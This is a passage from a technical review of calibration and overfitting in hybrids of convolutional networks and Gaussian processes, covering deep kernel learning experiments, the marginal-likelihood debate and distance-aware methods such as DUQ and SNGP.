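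With LeNet, dropout made GPDNN perform about as well as CNN+GP(RF). Both had an error of 17.2% and an ECE of 0.012, and their NLLs were 0.531 and 0.535. The two models approximate the Gaussian process differently, but apparently neither the approximation nor the kernel mattered here. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet, GPDNN had the lower ECE, 0.036 compared with 0.051, but it misclassified 19.0% of the images compared with 11.1%, and its NLL was almost twice as high.

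GPDNN with dropout failed on CIFAR-100, with an error of 82% and an NLL of 8.6. Giving all 100 classes equal probability would have scored an NLL of 4.6. Because accuracy was only 18%, underconfidence can account for at most 0.18 of the ECE of 0.527, so the model must have been badly overconfident. The poor result looks more like a failure of training than a property of Gaussian processes. Bradshaw and colleagues needed softmax pretraining for a hybrid with only 40 layers, whereas Tran and colleagues used a ResNet with 150 convolutional layers and do not describe such pretraining for GPDNN.

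The dropout network without a Gaussian process was about as good as CNN+GP(RF), which the paper calls perhaps surprising. Across the three CIFAR set-ups and four training set sizes, the diagrams show a lower ECE for CNN+GP(RF) in only 4 of 12 cases. It had the lower Brier score in all 8 ResNet cases, while the dropout network had the lower score in all 4 LeNet cases. The extra hidden layer may explain the advantage with the ResNets. In pictures of the first two convolutional layers, the filters of CNN+GP(RF) resemble those of the dropout network and look quite different from those of a plain network.

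Against temperature scaling, CNN+GP(RF) had the lower ECE in 2 of 12 cases and the lower Brier score in all 12. With LeNet and all of CIFAR-10, for example, its Brier score was 0.270, against 0.442 for temperature scaling, although both ECEs were small. The difference is mostly in refinement, because dropout made the network better at telling the classes apart, which a temperature can't do. Tran and colleagues consider their model considerably better than temperature scaling overall, partly because it needs no held-out images. They attribute temperature scaling's good ECE to its optimising ECE after training, though the recipe of Guo and colleagues minimises NLL.

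Tran and colleagues did not test a dropout network with a fitted temperature, so we can't tell whether the Gaussian process adds anything beyond the best simple alternative. They also did not fit a temperature to GPDNN or SVDKL, so we don't know how much of those models' calibration error this would have removed.

Gia-Lac Tran, the first author, returned to the question in a doctoral thesis, *Advances in deep Gaussian processes* (2020). Tran speculates that the earlier hybrids were overconfident because their kernels have many parameters, the weights of the network, which make overfitting more likely. The thesis does not test this separately. Tran credits the Bayesian treatment of the filters with the gains in both accuracy and calibration, and notes that it takes a lot of computation because of the repeated runs at test time.

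### Stacking Gaussian processes

A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next. Tran and colleagues put one to ten such layers on the convolutional features for CIFAR-10, and also passed the original features to every layer to avoid known problems with very deep stacks. More layers slightly lowered the error, NLL and Brier score. ECE rose but stayed around 0.03.

This resembles Guo and colleagues' finding that adding capacity to ordinary networks improved classification but harmed calibration. Since the Brier score still improved, the gain in refinement must have outweighed the loss in calibration. The experiment covers one dataset, and the changes were small. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025) still write that too little work has compared the calibration of these models with that of baselines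 such as deep ensembles.

### When the metrics disagree

Tran and colleagues also replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, with the structured version of their Gaussian process. They compared this model to AlexNet with dropout.

| Dataset | Model | Error | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN+GP(SORF) | 17.2% | 0.522 | 0.063 | 0.250 |
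| CIFAR-10 | Dropout network | 18.1% | 0.591 | 0.110 | 0.276 |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN+GP(SORF) | 45.9% | 1.806 | 0.127 | 0.612 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout network | 59.4% | 2.434 | 0.058 | 0.732 |

On CIFAR-10 the Gaussian process model was better on all four measures (error, NLL, Brier score and ECE). On CIFAR-100 it had better error, NLL and Brier score, but its ECE was more than twice that of the dropout network. The dropout network classified only 40.6% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, and its confidence was close to that figure. The Gaussian process model classified 54.1% correctly, but its confidence was off by about 13 percentage points on average.

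Squaring the ECEs suggests that miscalibration adds roughly 0.016 to the Gaussian process model's Brier score and 0.003 to the dropout network's. The Gaussian process model's Brier score is still 0.12 lower, and nearly all of that difference is refinement. A user who could fit a temperature afterwards would do better with the Gaussian process model despite its higher ECE, because a temperature can correct much of its miscalibration but cannot raise the dropout network's accuracy, which is 13.5 points lower.

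The comparison is weak evidence that the Gaussian process itself caused the improvement. AlexNet's fully connected layers hold most of its weights, and replacing them reduced the model from 30 million parameters to 2.3 million. Tran and colleagues attribute the improvement to this reduction. A smaller ordinary layer might have done as well, but they did not try one.

### Letters instead of digits

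A Gaussian process should have its clearest advantage on unfamiliar images. Bradshaw and colleagues had reported that, on new domains, their hybrids lost less likelihood than ordinary networks and gave more uncertain outputs. Tran and colleagues ran a similar test by training models on MNIST and showing them not-MNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many typefaces. None of the ten digit labels is correct for a letter, so accuracy and ECE are meaningless here. They instead measured the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when the model is certain and 2.30 when it gives all ten digits the same probability. A good model should have low entropy on digits and high entropy on letters.

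CNN+GP(RF) and the dropout network both did considerably better than temperature scaling, which still gave many low-entropy predictions on letters, particularly with a ResNet. The temperature was chosen on digits, so there was no reason to expect it to suit letters. This is the only test in which the methods with averaging clearly beat temperature scaling at assigning confidence, and here too an ordinary network with dropout did about as well as CNN+GP(RF).

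GPDNN was highly uncertain about the letters when it used LeNet features, which agrees with the earlier claim, but with ResNet features a large fraction of its predictions on letters had low entropy. Tran and colleagues suspect the cause is the inducing points, which capture uncertainty away from the training data but not for test points close to it. In other words, the deeper network placed some letters near digits in feature space, a mild case of feature collapse.

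### How far the results reach

Tran and colleagues conclude that Gaussian processes "cannot cure the issues of miscalibration" in convolutional networks, and that combining the two does not generally improve on standard networks. They hope that better approximations will change this. Their results support the first conclusion well for the three hybrids they tested, with the training they used. The results do not justify that conclusion for Gaussian process layers in general, because the kernel parameters in their own model were fixed, the competing models ran on existing code with new architectures, and one of those competing models clearly failed to train.

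All the images in the study were 32 pixels wide or smaller. Without augmentation, the plain networks probably overfitted more than they would in practice, which favours any method that regularises the filters. The study included no deep ensemble and no blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs. For the reliability diagrams, Tran and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 runs of GPDNN, the convolutional Gaussian process, CNN+GP(RF) and the dropout LeNet three times.

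## Experiments on how the combined model is trained

In 2021, Ober and colleagues tested whether deep kernels overfit because they have so many parameters, as Tran had suspected. They compared networks of the same depth with and without a Gaussian process on top, varied the batch size and training procedure, and found that training a network through the marginal likelihood can overfit more than ordinary training. Wilson and colleagues disputed their explanation for this in 2025, but the measurements do not depend on that explanation.

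### The two parts of the marginal likelihood

For regression, the marginal likelihood has a closed form. With n training outputs y, the table of kernel values K and the noise variance σ², its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term is the data fit, which is strongly negative when the outputs are very unlike those the kernel would produce. The second is the complexity penalty, which is larger for kernels that could have produced many different datasets, because the determinant |K + σ²I| measures how widely the prior spreads its probability over possible outputs. Correlation between outputs makes the penalty smaller. For two outputs with variance 1, correlation ρ and no noise, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is 1 when the outputs are uncorrelated and 0.19 when ρ is 0.9. Many researchers expected the balance between the two terms to protect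 deep kernel learning from overfitting without held-out data.

Ober and colleagues examined what happens to this balance when the kernel has a learnable amplitude, as nearly all kernels do. Write K = s²R, where R contains only correlations, and σ² = s²τ. With A = R + τI, the log marginal likelihood becomes

−(n/2) log s² − ½ log|A| − yᵀA⁻¹y / (2s²) − (n/2) log 2π.

At the best value of s², the derivative with respect to s² is zero:

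−n/(2s²) + yᵀA⁻¹y / (2s⁴) = 0, and therefore s² = yᵀA⁻¹y / n.

Substituting this value into the data-fit term, −yᵀA⁻¹y / (2s²), gives exactly −n/2, whatever the correlations in R (their Proposition 1). After training, all models with a learnable amplitude therefore have the same data fit, and their marginal likelihoods differ only in the complexity penalty, (n/2) log s² + ½ log|A|.

From this they inferred how a flexible kernel overfits. Training can't reduce s² much without harming the fit, so in their account it mainly reduces log|A|, which it can do by correlating the training points as strongly as possible. A kernel with only an amplitude and a length scale has limited ability to do this, but a network can rearrange its features until all the points are highly correlated, with little harm to the fit. The model then predicts less well on new inputs.

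The proposition covers only regression. Classifiers are trained on the variational objective instead, but Ober and colleagues expect a similar tendency because the objective's Kullback–Leibler term contains ½ log|K| for the inducing points. They add that overfitting can do little to reduce a plain network's loss once its cross-entropy on the training images is close to zero, whereas stronger correlations can still improve the variational objective.

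### The reply of 2025

Wilson and colleagues object that the fitted s² is not a constant. It depends on the labels and on every other kernel parameter, and writing it out turns the complexity penalty into

(n/2) log( yᵀA⁻¹y / n ) + ½ log|A|.

The first part is effectively a data-fit term. It grows when the kernel correlates points whose outputs differ, so maximising the marginal likelihood requires more than minimising log|A|.

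Two noise-free training points are enough to check this. Their outputs are either equal (1 and 1) or opposite (1 and −1). The table gives the change in the log marginal likelihood relative to uncorrelated points, with s² set to its best value in each case.

| Correlation | Change from log\|A\| alone | Total change, equal outputs | Total change, opposite outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
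| 0.5 | +0.14 | +0.55 | −0.55 |
| 0.9 | +0.83 | +1.47 | −1.47 |
| 0.99 | +1.96 | +2.65 | −2.65 |

The determinant alone favours correlation in both cases, but once the fitted s² is included, correlating points with opposite outputs lowers the marginal likelihood. The reply is right about this. Proposition 1 is correct, but it doesn't imply that the kernel gains by correlating all the points.

The reply adds that a radial basis function kernel could also shrink log|A| with an enormous length scale, yet in practice ordinary Gaussian processes do not learn nearly straight lines. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022), which Wilson co-wrote, qualifies this. It drew 100 datasets from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 4 and fitted the length scale by marginal likelihood. The fitted values were consistently too long,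 particularly with fewer than 20 points, and the bias disappeared as the data grew.

The two-point example also suggests how a deep kernel can overfit even after the correction. When the outputs are equal, the marginal likelihood grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. A kernel that could set the correlation of each pair separately would push the correlation of every agreeing pair towards 1 and keep disagreeing pairs apart. Lotfi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which maximising the marginal likelihood over an unconstrained covariance matrix returns the empirical covariance of the data, which only restates the training outputs. A network with enough weights can come close to this by moving training images with the same label together, whether or not new images of that class would land in the same place. The harm then comes from correlations that match the training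 labels too closely, and it can occur even if the kernel doesn't correlate every pair of images.

This account is narrower than the one Ober and colleagues gave, and neither side has tested it. The reply contains no experiments, so it does not refute the overfitting that Ober and colleagues measured. It acknowledges that the marginal likelihood can be misaligned with performance on new data, "as with any likelihood", and that training a deep kernel takes care. It also maintains that training on the full dataset at once often works well, but it cites applications rather than comparisons to support this.

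Ober and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer, but recent papers still use their explanation. *DTI-GP* (2025), on drugs and their protein targets, attributes overfitting in deep kernels to overcorrelated inputs, and *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) cites the same risk. Both describe training on small batches as a remedy.

### Two hundred points and 5,000 digits

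The clearest overfitting appeared in a problem with one input variable and 200 noisy training points. Ober and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with a squared exponential (radial basis function) kernel, a deep kernel with two hidden layers, and a plain network with the same hidden layers. They trained all three on the full dataset at each step. The ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth curve. The deep kernel gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, and it overfitted more than the plain network.

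Over five random starts, the deep kernel's data-fit term settled near −100, as Proposition 1 predicts for 200 points. The marginal likelihood had large spikes during training and ended at different values in different runs, and the runs with the highest values had the strongest correlations. In one plot, the correlation was close to 1 over the entire input range, which the reply does not explain. *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar failure with 20 training points. Exact deep kernel learning was biased and overconfident outside the range of the data.

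On images, the smallest test used the first 5,000 digits of MNIST and a large fully connected network, without convolutions. Ober and colleagues trained the network with a softmax and then continued in three ways, always with all 5,000 images in each step:

- The plain network kept training. Its loss was almost zero, and its test accuracy did not fall.
- A deep kernel model trained the network and the Gaussian process jointly. It also reached a low loss but overfitted significantly.
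- A Gaussian process trained on the frozen features. It had the highest loss of the three and the best test accuracy, by a small margin.

They did not report ECE here, so the experiment bears on accuracy and overfitting, not directly on calibration.

Small batches reduced the damage. Ober and colleagues trained deep kernels on five standard tabular regression datasets, first on the full data and then in small batches. The table gives the training objective per data point and the average log-likelihood of test points. Higher is better for both.

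| Dataset | Objective, full data | Test, full data | Objective, small batches | Test, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.47 | −67.55 | 0.47 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 3.01 | −2.63 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 1.41 | 1.33 | 2.62 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.57 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −0.32 | −1.86 | −0.35 | −1.29 |

Small batches gave better test results on all five datasets, although the training objective was lower on four of them. For Boston and Energy, the comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in training objective, because the full-data objective is the exact marginal likelihood and the small-batch objective is only a lower bound on it. The plain network also overfitted badly when trained on the full data. Its test log-likelihood on Boston was −132, worse than the deep kernel's, but it did better than the deep kernel on Energy, Power and Protein.

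### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The calibration measurements come from CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer ResNet. Ober and colleagues added an extra layer that reduces each image to 10 features. The plain network feeds these into a linear softmax layer, and the hybrid feeds them into Gaussian processes with 1,000 inducing points, so the two models have the same depth. They trained the plain network for 160 passes through the data and used it as the starting point for three further models:

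1. The same network, trained for another 160 passes. This controls for the additional training that the hybrids receive.
2. A Gaussian process on frozen features, trained for 80 passes while the network's weights stay fixed.
3. The same Gaussian process, followed by 80 passes of joint tuning in which the network's weights change too.

They repeated this with and without data augmentation and with batches of 100 and 500 images. Accuracy was 78% to 79% without augmentation and 86% to 87% with it, regardless of the model's last layer. All numbers are averages of three runs.

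| Model | Batch size | NLL, no augmentation | ECE, no augmentation | NLL, augmentation | ECE, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100 | 2.05 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Plain network, trained further | 100 | 2.30 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| GP on frozen features | 100 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| GP, tuned jointly | 100 | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Plain network, trained further | 500 | 2.88 | 0.19 | 1.38 | 0.12 |
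| GP on frozen features | 500 | 1.07 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| GP, tuned jointly | 500 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

No model in this table had an ECE close to zero. The lowest was 0.13 without augmentation and 0.09 with it. The plain network's accuracy was 79%, so its ECE from overconfidence could be at most 0.21, and its actual ECE of 0.18 was close to that limit. All of this error was probably overconfidence, since the network classified every training image correctly. In that case, its average confidence was about 0.97.

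The lower ECE values elsewhere in the paper come from models that failed to learn. Training the hybrid from random weights gave an ECE of 0.10 but an accuracy of only 63%. With 50 features instead of 10, the same procedure gave an ECE of 0.00 and an accuracy of 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Averaging over three runs can hide such failures. With five features, the Gaussian process on frozen features had an ECE of 0.09, apparently a large improvement. But its average training accuracy was 70%, as two perfect runs and one run at 10% would give. If the failed run had an ECE near zero, the two successful runs averaged about 0.135, the same as with ten features.

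The table supports three separate comparisons, which have different answers.

### Gaussian process against plain network

The cleanest test compares the plain network with a Gaussian process on its frozen features, because only the last layer differs. Without augmentation, the Gaussian process lowered ECE from 0.18 to 0.14 and NLL from 2.05 to 1.14. Accuracy hardly changed, so the drop in NLL reflects better probabilities. Most of the drop came from misclassified images, where the average NLL fell from 8.87 to 5.10, meaning the probability of the true class rose from roughly 0.0001 to 0.006. These images account for nearly all of the NLL in both models. In the plain network, they are 21% of the images and contribute 1.86 of the 2.05.

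With augmentation, the benefit of the Gaussian process almost disappeared. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 for both models, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) fell only from 0.70 to 0.68. The Gaussian process therefore helped mainly when the network was badly overfitted.

The size of the benefit depends on the baseline network. Further training made the plain network's probabilities worse, so compared with that control, the Gaussian process on frozen features still improves ECE with augmentation, from 0.11 to 0.09. But a user with a finished network does not need to train it further, so the relevant baseline for that user is the network before the extra training.

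Ober and colleagues did not fit a temperature to the plain network or refit a regularised linear layer on the frozen features. Their experiment can therefore show that replacing the last layer caused the improvement, but not that the Gaussian process's variance did. Given the results of Guo and colleagues, a single temperature would probably have reduced the calibration error more than the Gaussian process did.

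### Joint tuning against frozen features

With batches of 100 images, freezing the network's weights made little difference. Without augmentation, the ECE was 0.15 with joint tuning and 0.14 with frozen weights. With augmentation, both had an ECE of 0.09, and joint tuning had a slightly better NLL, at 0.64 against 0.68.

With batches of 500, tuning softmax-trained features jointly with the Gaussian process gave clearly worse probabilities than freezing them. With augmentation, joint tuning had an ECE of 0.11 and an NLL of 0.84, compared with 0.09 and 0.67 for frozen features. Without augmentation, the NLL was 1.45 for joint tuning and 1.07 for frozen features.

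Ober and colleagues conclude that the noise in small batches regularises the model, and that this matters more for deep kernels than for plain networks. The CIFAR-10 results support the first claim better than the second. Going from 100 to 500 images per batch raised the NLL of the jointly tuned hybrid by 28% without augmentation and 31% with it, and that of the plain network with further training by 25% and 53%, respectively. The regression experiments offer more support for the second claim.

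Ober and colleagues kept the number of gradient steps equal across batch sizes, so training with batches of 500 used each image five times as often. Some of the extra overfitting could come from these additional passes rather than from the change in gradient noise, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

In *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022) see no clear consensus on how to train deep kernel Gaussian processes. They learn the network's weights across many related tasks and fit only the few parameters of the base kernel to each new task, which limits how far the kernel can adapt to a small set of labels.

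### High against low marginal likelihood

In one important case on CIFAR-10, a higher variational objective came with worse predictions, contrary to what people who train by marginal likelihood assume. With augmentation and batches of 500, the objective per image was −0.01 with joint tuning and −0.06 with frozen features, but joint tuning gave worse test NLL and ECE. Increasing the batch size for joint tuning from 100 to 500 improved the objective from −0.03 to −0.01 but raised ECE from 0.09 to 0.11.

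The pattern was stronger in a regression task where the models estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Larger batches raised the objective for joint tuning from 1.03 to 1.43 per image. The typical error in age shrank slightly, but the model became much too sure of its estimates, and the average test log-likelihood fell from −4.7 to −10.4. The runs varied a good deal, with standard errors of 1.4 and 2.9.

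The results show that a higher marginal likelihood is no guide to calibration when the kernel contains a whole network. They do not establish that raising the marginal likelihood in itself causes overfitting, because the training procedures also differed in batch size, training length and how freely the network's weights could change.

### Sampling the network's weights

If fitting millions of kernel parameters to one best value causes the trouble, averaging over many plausible values should help. Ober and colleagues tried this on the 200-point problem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate sampling method that uses all the data at every step. The jagged fit disappeared, and the uncertainty beyond the data was larger than with the ordinary Gaussian process.

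For images they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point. This method works with small batches but is less exact. They started from the trained network, ran the sampler for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 without augmentation, and then averaged predictions over another 100 passes. The hybrid had an ECE of 0.13 and an NLL of 1.11, compared with 0.18 and 1.89 for the plain network with the same sampling.

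The hybrid was better calibrated than the plain network, but sampling contributed little to the gap. Without sampling, the hybrid already had an ECE of 0.15 and the plain network 0.18. The Gaussian process on frozen features, which needs no sampling, reached 0.14 with the same batch size. Tran and colleagues had obtained much larger gains on CIFAR-10 with dropout on the filters. Sampling probably had little effect here because a short run from one starting point stays close to that point, so the samples make similar predictions. Sampling helped far more in the age task, where it raised the hybrid's test log-likelihood from −4.7 to 0.42 and the plain network's from −48.7 to 0.39, leaving the Gaussian process with almost no advantage.

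### The conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues propose changing the objective. The log marginal likelihood can be written as a sum of predictions,

log p(D) = Σᵢ log p(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁),

in which the model predicts each data point from those before it. The early terms measure how well the prior guesses with almost no data. They count as much as the late terms, although only the late ones resemble the task of predicting new data from a full training set. The conditional marginal likelihood drops the first m − 1 terms and keeps

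Σᵢ₌ₘ log p(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁).

Suppose we want to estimate an unknown number from measurements with noise of variance 1, and the first measurement is 5. A prior centred on zero with variance 25 gives this measurement a log-probability of −3.0, while a vague prior with variance one million gives it −7.8. The marginal likelihood is therefore about 120 times higher under the first prior. But after this measurement, the two posteriors have means of 4.8 and 5.0 and variances of nearly 1, so their later predictions are almost identical. Dropping the first measurement's term from the log marginal likelihood removes this irrelevant difference between the priors.

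In deep kernel learning, Lotfi and colleagues set the cut-off at 90% of the training data, so the objective becomes the probability of the last 10% given the rest. On regression datasets, training with this objective beat training with the ordinary marginal likelihood when data were scarce, and the gap closed as the data grew. It also helped when a deep kernel trained on one task was applied to another, such as classifying handwritten characters from a new collection or estimating the pose of unfamiliar heads. Each result averages ten random starts. They reported error and test likelihood for these tasks, not ECE.

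Lotfi and colleagues expect the method to reduce underfitting, which occurs when the marginal likelihood is low for good priors because they also permit many bad functions. They do not expect it to prevent overfitting, the problem Ober and colleagues found, because training still fits the kernel's parameters to the last 10% of the data. Temperature scaling also fits to data outside the main training set, but it has one parameter, while a deep kernel has millions. The 2025 reply still recommends the conditional version as one remedy, along with weight decay and a fully Bayesian treatment.

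In another experiment in the same paper, Lotfi and colleagues used an approximate marginal likelihood to rank 25 Bayesian convolutional networks of different sizes, without Gaussian process layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a broad prior on the weights, networks with higher marginal likelihood tended to have lower test accuracy. Ranking by the conditional marginal likelihood agreed much better with test accuracy, except for the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident. Temperature scaling brought those networks closer to the pattern. Even the conditional version therefore partly measures calibration, so a poorly calibrated network can score badly on it while classifying well.

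### Newer ways of training the layer

Zhao and colleagues change the layer to make joint training easier. Their deep additive kernel maps the network's features to a smaller set of numbers, gives each number its own one-dimensional Gaussian process, and adds up the results. With the inducing points on a fixed grid and the kernel exp(−|x − x′|/θ), computation grows only linearly with the number of inducing points. The layer is then equivalent to a Bayesian linear layer on fixed functions of the features, with independent Gaussian weights.

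They compared it with a plain network, SVDKL, and amortized variational deep kernel learning, a 2024 method in which a second network chooses the inducing points separately for each input. All models used augmentation and weight decay. They used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer one on CIFAR-100. The table gives averages of three runs with batches of 128.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
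|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 94.7% | 0.252 | 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVDKL | 93.4% | 0.312 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-10 | Amortized variational | 94.2% | 0.352 | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep additive kernel | 94.8% | 0.256 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain network | 75.9% | 1.018 | 0.086 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVDKL | 74.5% | 1.041 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep additive kernel | 76.8% | 1.001 | 0.041 |

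On CIFAR-10, where the plain network was much better than the one Ober and colleagues used, no Gaussian process layer improved calibration. The gains they found with an overfitted network trained without data augmentation seem not to carry over to a well-trained one. On CIFAR-100, both hybrids roughly halved the ECE, but NLL barely changed. This is the most favourable recent result for a Gaussian process layer on ordinary test images, but the comparison again lacks a plain network with a fitted temperature. Guo and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.013 on CIFAR-100 by fitting a temperature, starting from a higher ECE.

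Batches of 1,024 hurt the hybrids here as well. On CIFAR-100, SVDKL's ECE rose from 0.049 to 0.148 and its accuracy fell to 66.5%. The deep additive kernel's ECE rose only to 0.056, with an accuracy of 70.4%. The amortized method kept its accuracy at 77.1% but was clearly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.175. Zhao and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data constant, so the larger batches meant about one eighth as many gradient steps, whereas Ober and colleagues had kept the number of steps constant. The hybrids deteriorated under both arrangements, which is stronger evidence of sensitivity to batch size than either experiment alone. Their tables give no figures for the plain network with the larger batches, so they don't show how much of the deterioration is specific to Gaussian processes.

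A standard Gaussian process with 512 inducing points reached only 1.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, with an NLL of 4.605 and the lowest ECE in the study, 0.003. The NLL equals ln 100, so the model was giving every class the same probability.

*Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares a new way of approximating the posterior of stacked Gaussian processes with another, using features from a 50-layer ResNet. On clothing images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the new method had the better ECE or Brier score in four of six comparisons and lost narrowly on CIFAR-10. The results come from a single run of 30 passes, and the paper describes the method as "not a silver-bullet calibration fix".

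Haule and Escudero (2026), in *Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification*, drop the marginal likelihood and train the network so that the similarity between two inputs matches a target of +1 when their labels agree and −1 when they differ. To classify a new image, the method compares it with labelled reference images and weights their labels by similarity. A version with a learned distance had a lower calibration error on CIFAR-10 than an earlier version based on the angle between feature vectors. The model is a kernel classifier with no Gaussian process posterior, so the result can't show whether a posterior variance is useful. With two classes, the training target is also the same matrix of label agreements that an unconstrained marginal likelihood converges to, so the new objective doesn't remove the incentive to memorise the training labels.

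## Ablation experiments with distance-aware networks

A Gaussian process layer can detect an unfamiliar image only if the network gives it different features from familiar images. Several research groups have therefore constrained the network to give dissimilar images dissimilar features, and added an output layer that measures distance. In ablations, they removed one component at a time and measured the effect. In the largest such study, nearly all of the calibration gain on photographs came from the Gaussian process layer rather than the constraint on the network. That study also tuned the Gaussian process layer in a way that resembles temperature scaling.

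### Feature collapse

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced the term "feature collapse" for when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. A Gaussian process on top of the network cannot fix this, because it assigns the same confidence to inputs with the same features.

Partial collapse is also harmful. In the earlier example with one training point and a noise variance of 0.1, an image whose features are at a distance of 3 from that point has a posterior variance of 1.00. If the network moves the features to a distance of 0.5, the variance drops to 0.29.

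Ordinary training does little to prevent collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard Gaussian, and a label that depends only on the sign of x₁ and some noise. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), although no training point had an x₂ near 1,000. This is a mistake if x₂ is a medical reading, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. Forcing a network to register every change in its input can also reduce accuracy, because many of those changes have nothing to do with the label.

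In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) showed the effect in two dimensions. They trained a network on two clouds of points, one per class, and then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and it mapped a point from an empty region onto one of the classes.

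They blame the objective of deep kernel learning and rely on Ober and colleagues' account of its complexity penalty, which the 2025 reply by Wilson and colleagues weakened. The penalty also involves only training images, while feature collapse concerns images outside the training set. Pulling the training images of a class together may make collapse more likely, but softmax training also pulls them together. Liu and colleagues suggested in 2022 that cross-entropy keeps pushing up the logits of training images, which stretches the feature space along the few directions that separate the classes and leaves the network insensitive to the others.

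### DUQ: distance to class centroids

The method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020 is called DUQ, for deterministic uncertainty quantification. It is not a Gaussian process, but it uses the same kind of kernel. Each class c has a centroid e, a point in feature space, and the score of that class is

K_c = exp( −‖W_c g(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) ),

where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates in the centroid and σ is a length scale. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a low highest score indicates an unfamiliar image. *probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, sets σ to 0.1. An average squared gap of 0.01 per coordinate then gives a score of 0.61, and a gap of 0.04 gives 0.14. The scores need not sum to one, so DUQ can reject every class at once, which a softmax cannot do.

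Training raises the score of the right class and lowers the others. To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )².

The gradient measures how quickly the total score changes with the pixels. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length one and grows when the gradient is longer or shorter. On two moons, a standard test with two interlocking half-moons, the penalty made DUQ certain near the training points and uncertain elsewhere. A deep ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes. When the penalty applied only to gradients that were too long, DUQ's uncertainty estimates were much worse.

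Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this speculative. The penalty controls the network's sensitivity along the gradient but not at right angles to it. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so the network could still ignore every change in the other 3,071 directions.

DUQ matched or beat deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images, both digits after training on clothing and house numbers after training on CIFAR-10. But it was less well calibrated than a plain network on ordinary images. In Liu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, DUQ had an ECE of 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and 0.119 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.023 and 0.085 for the plain network. It was also 1.3 percentage points less accurate on both datasets.

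DUQ is hard to train on larger problems. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), another group could not train a 50-layer ResNet with DUQ to a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They blamed the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalization, which limits the size of a layer's weights. With careful tuning, they could then train the network end to end, but its score for detecting house numbers varied widely between runs (88.7 ± 6.3). Liu and colleagues give a possible reason for such trouble. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction r(v) to their input v. Requiring a gradient of length one can push r towards zero, so that the block returns its input almost unchanged.

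### The minimax argument

SNGP, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2020, starts from decision theory. A classifier trained on images from one domain may later receive images from outside it, where the training data contain no information about the labels. Liu and colleagues look for the forecast that minimizes the worst-case loss over all possible label distributions there, measuring loss with a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

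For a single outside image with K classes and a forecast p, the Brier score when the true class is j equals

Σₖ pₖ² + 1 − 2pⱼ.

The worst case is the class with the smallest probability. A uniform forecast makes the sum of squares as small as possible and the smallest probability as large as possible, so it has the best worst case. With ten classes, its score is 0.90 whatever the true class is. A forecast of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others could score as badly as 1.81. Liu and colleagues prove the same for a broad family of scoring rules that includes the log score. The optimal forecast over the whole input space is then

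p(y | x) = q × p_in(y | x) + (1 − q) × 1/K,

where p_in is the forecast learned from the training domain and q is the probability that x belongs to that domain. If p_in gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and q is 0.6, the combined forecast for ten classes is 0.61.

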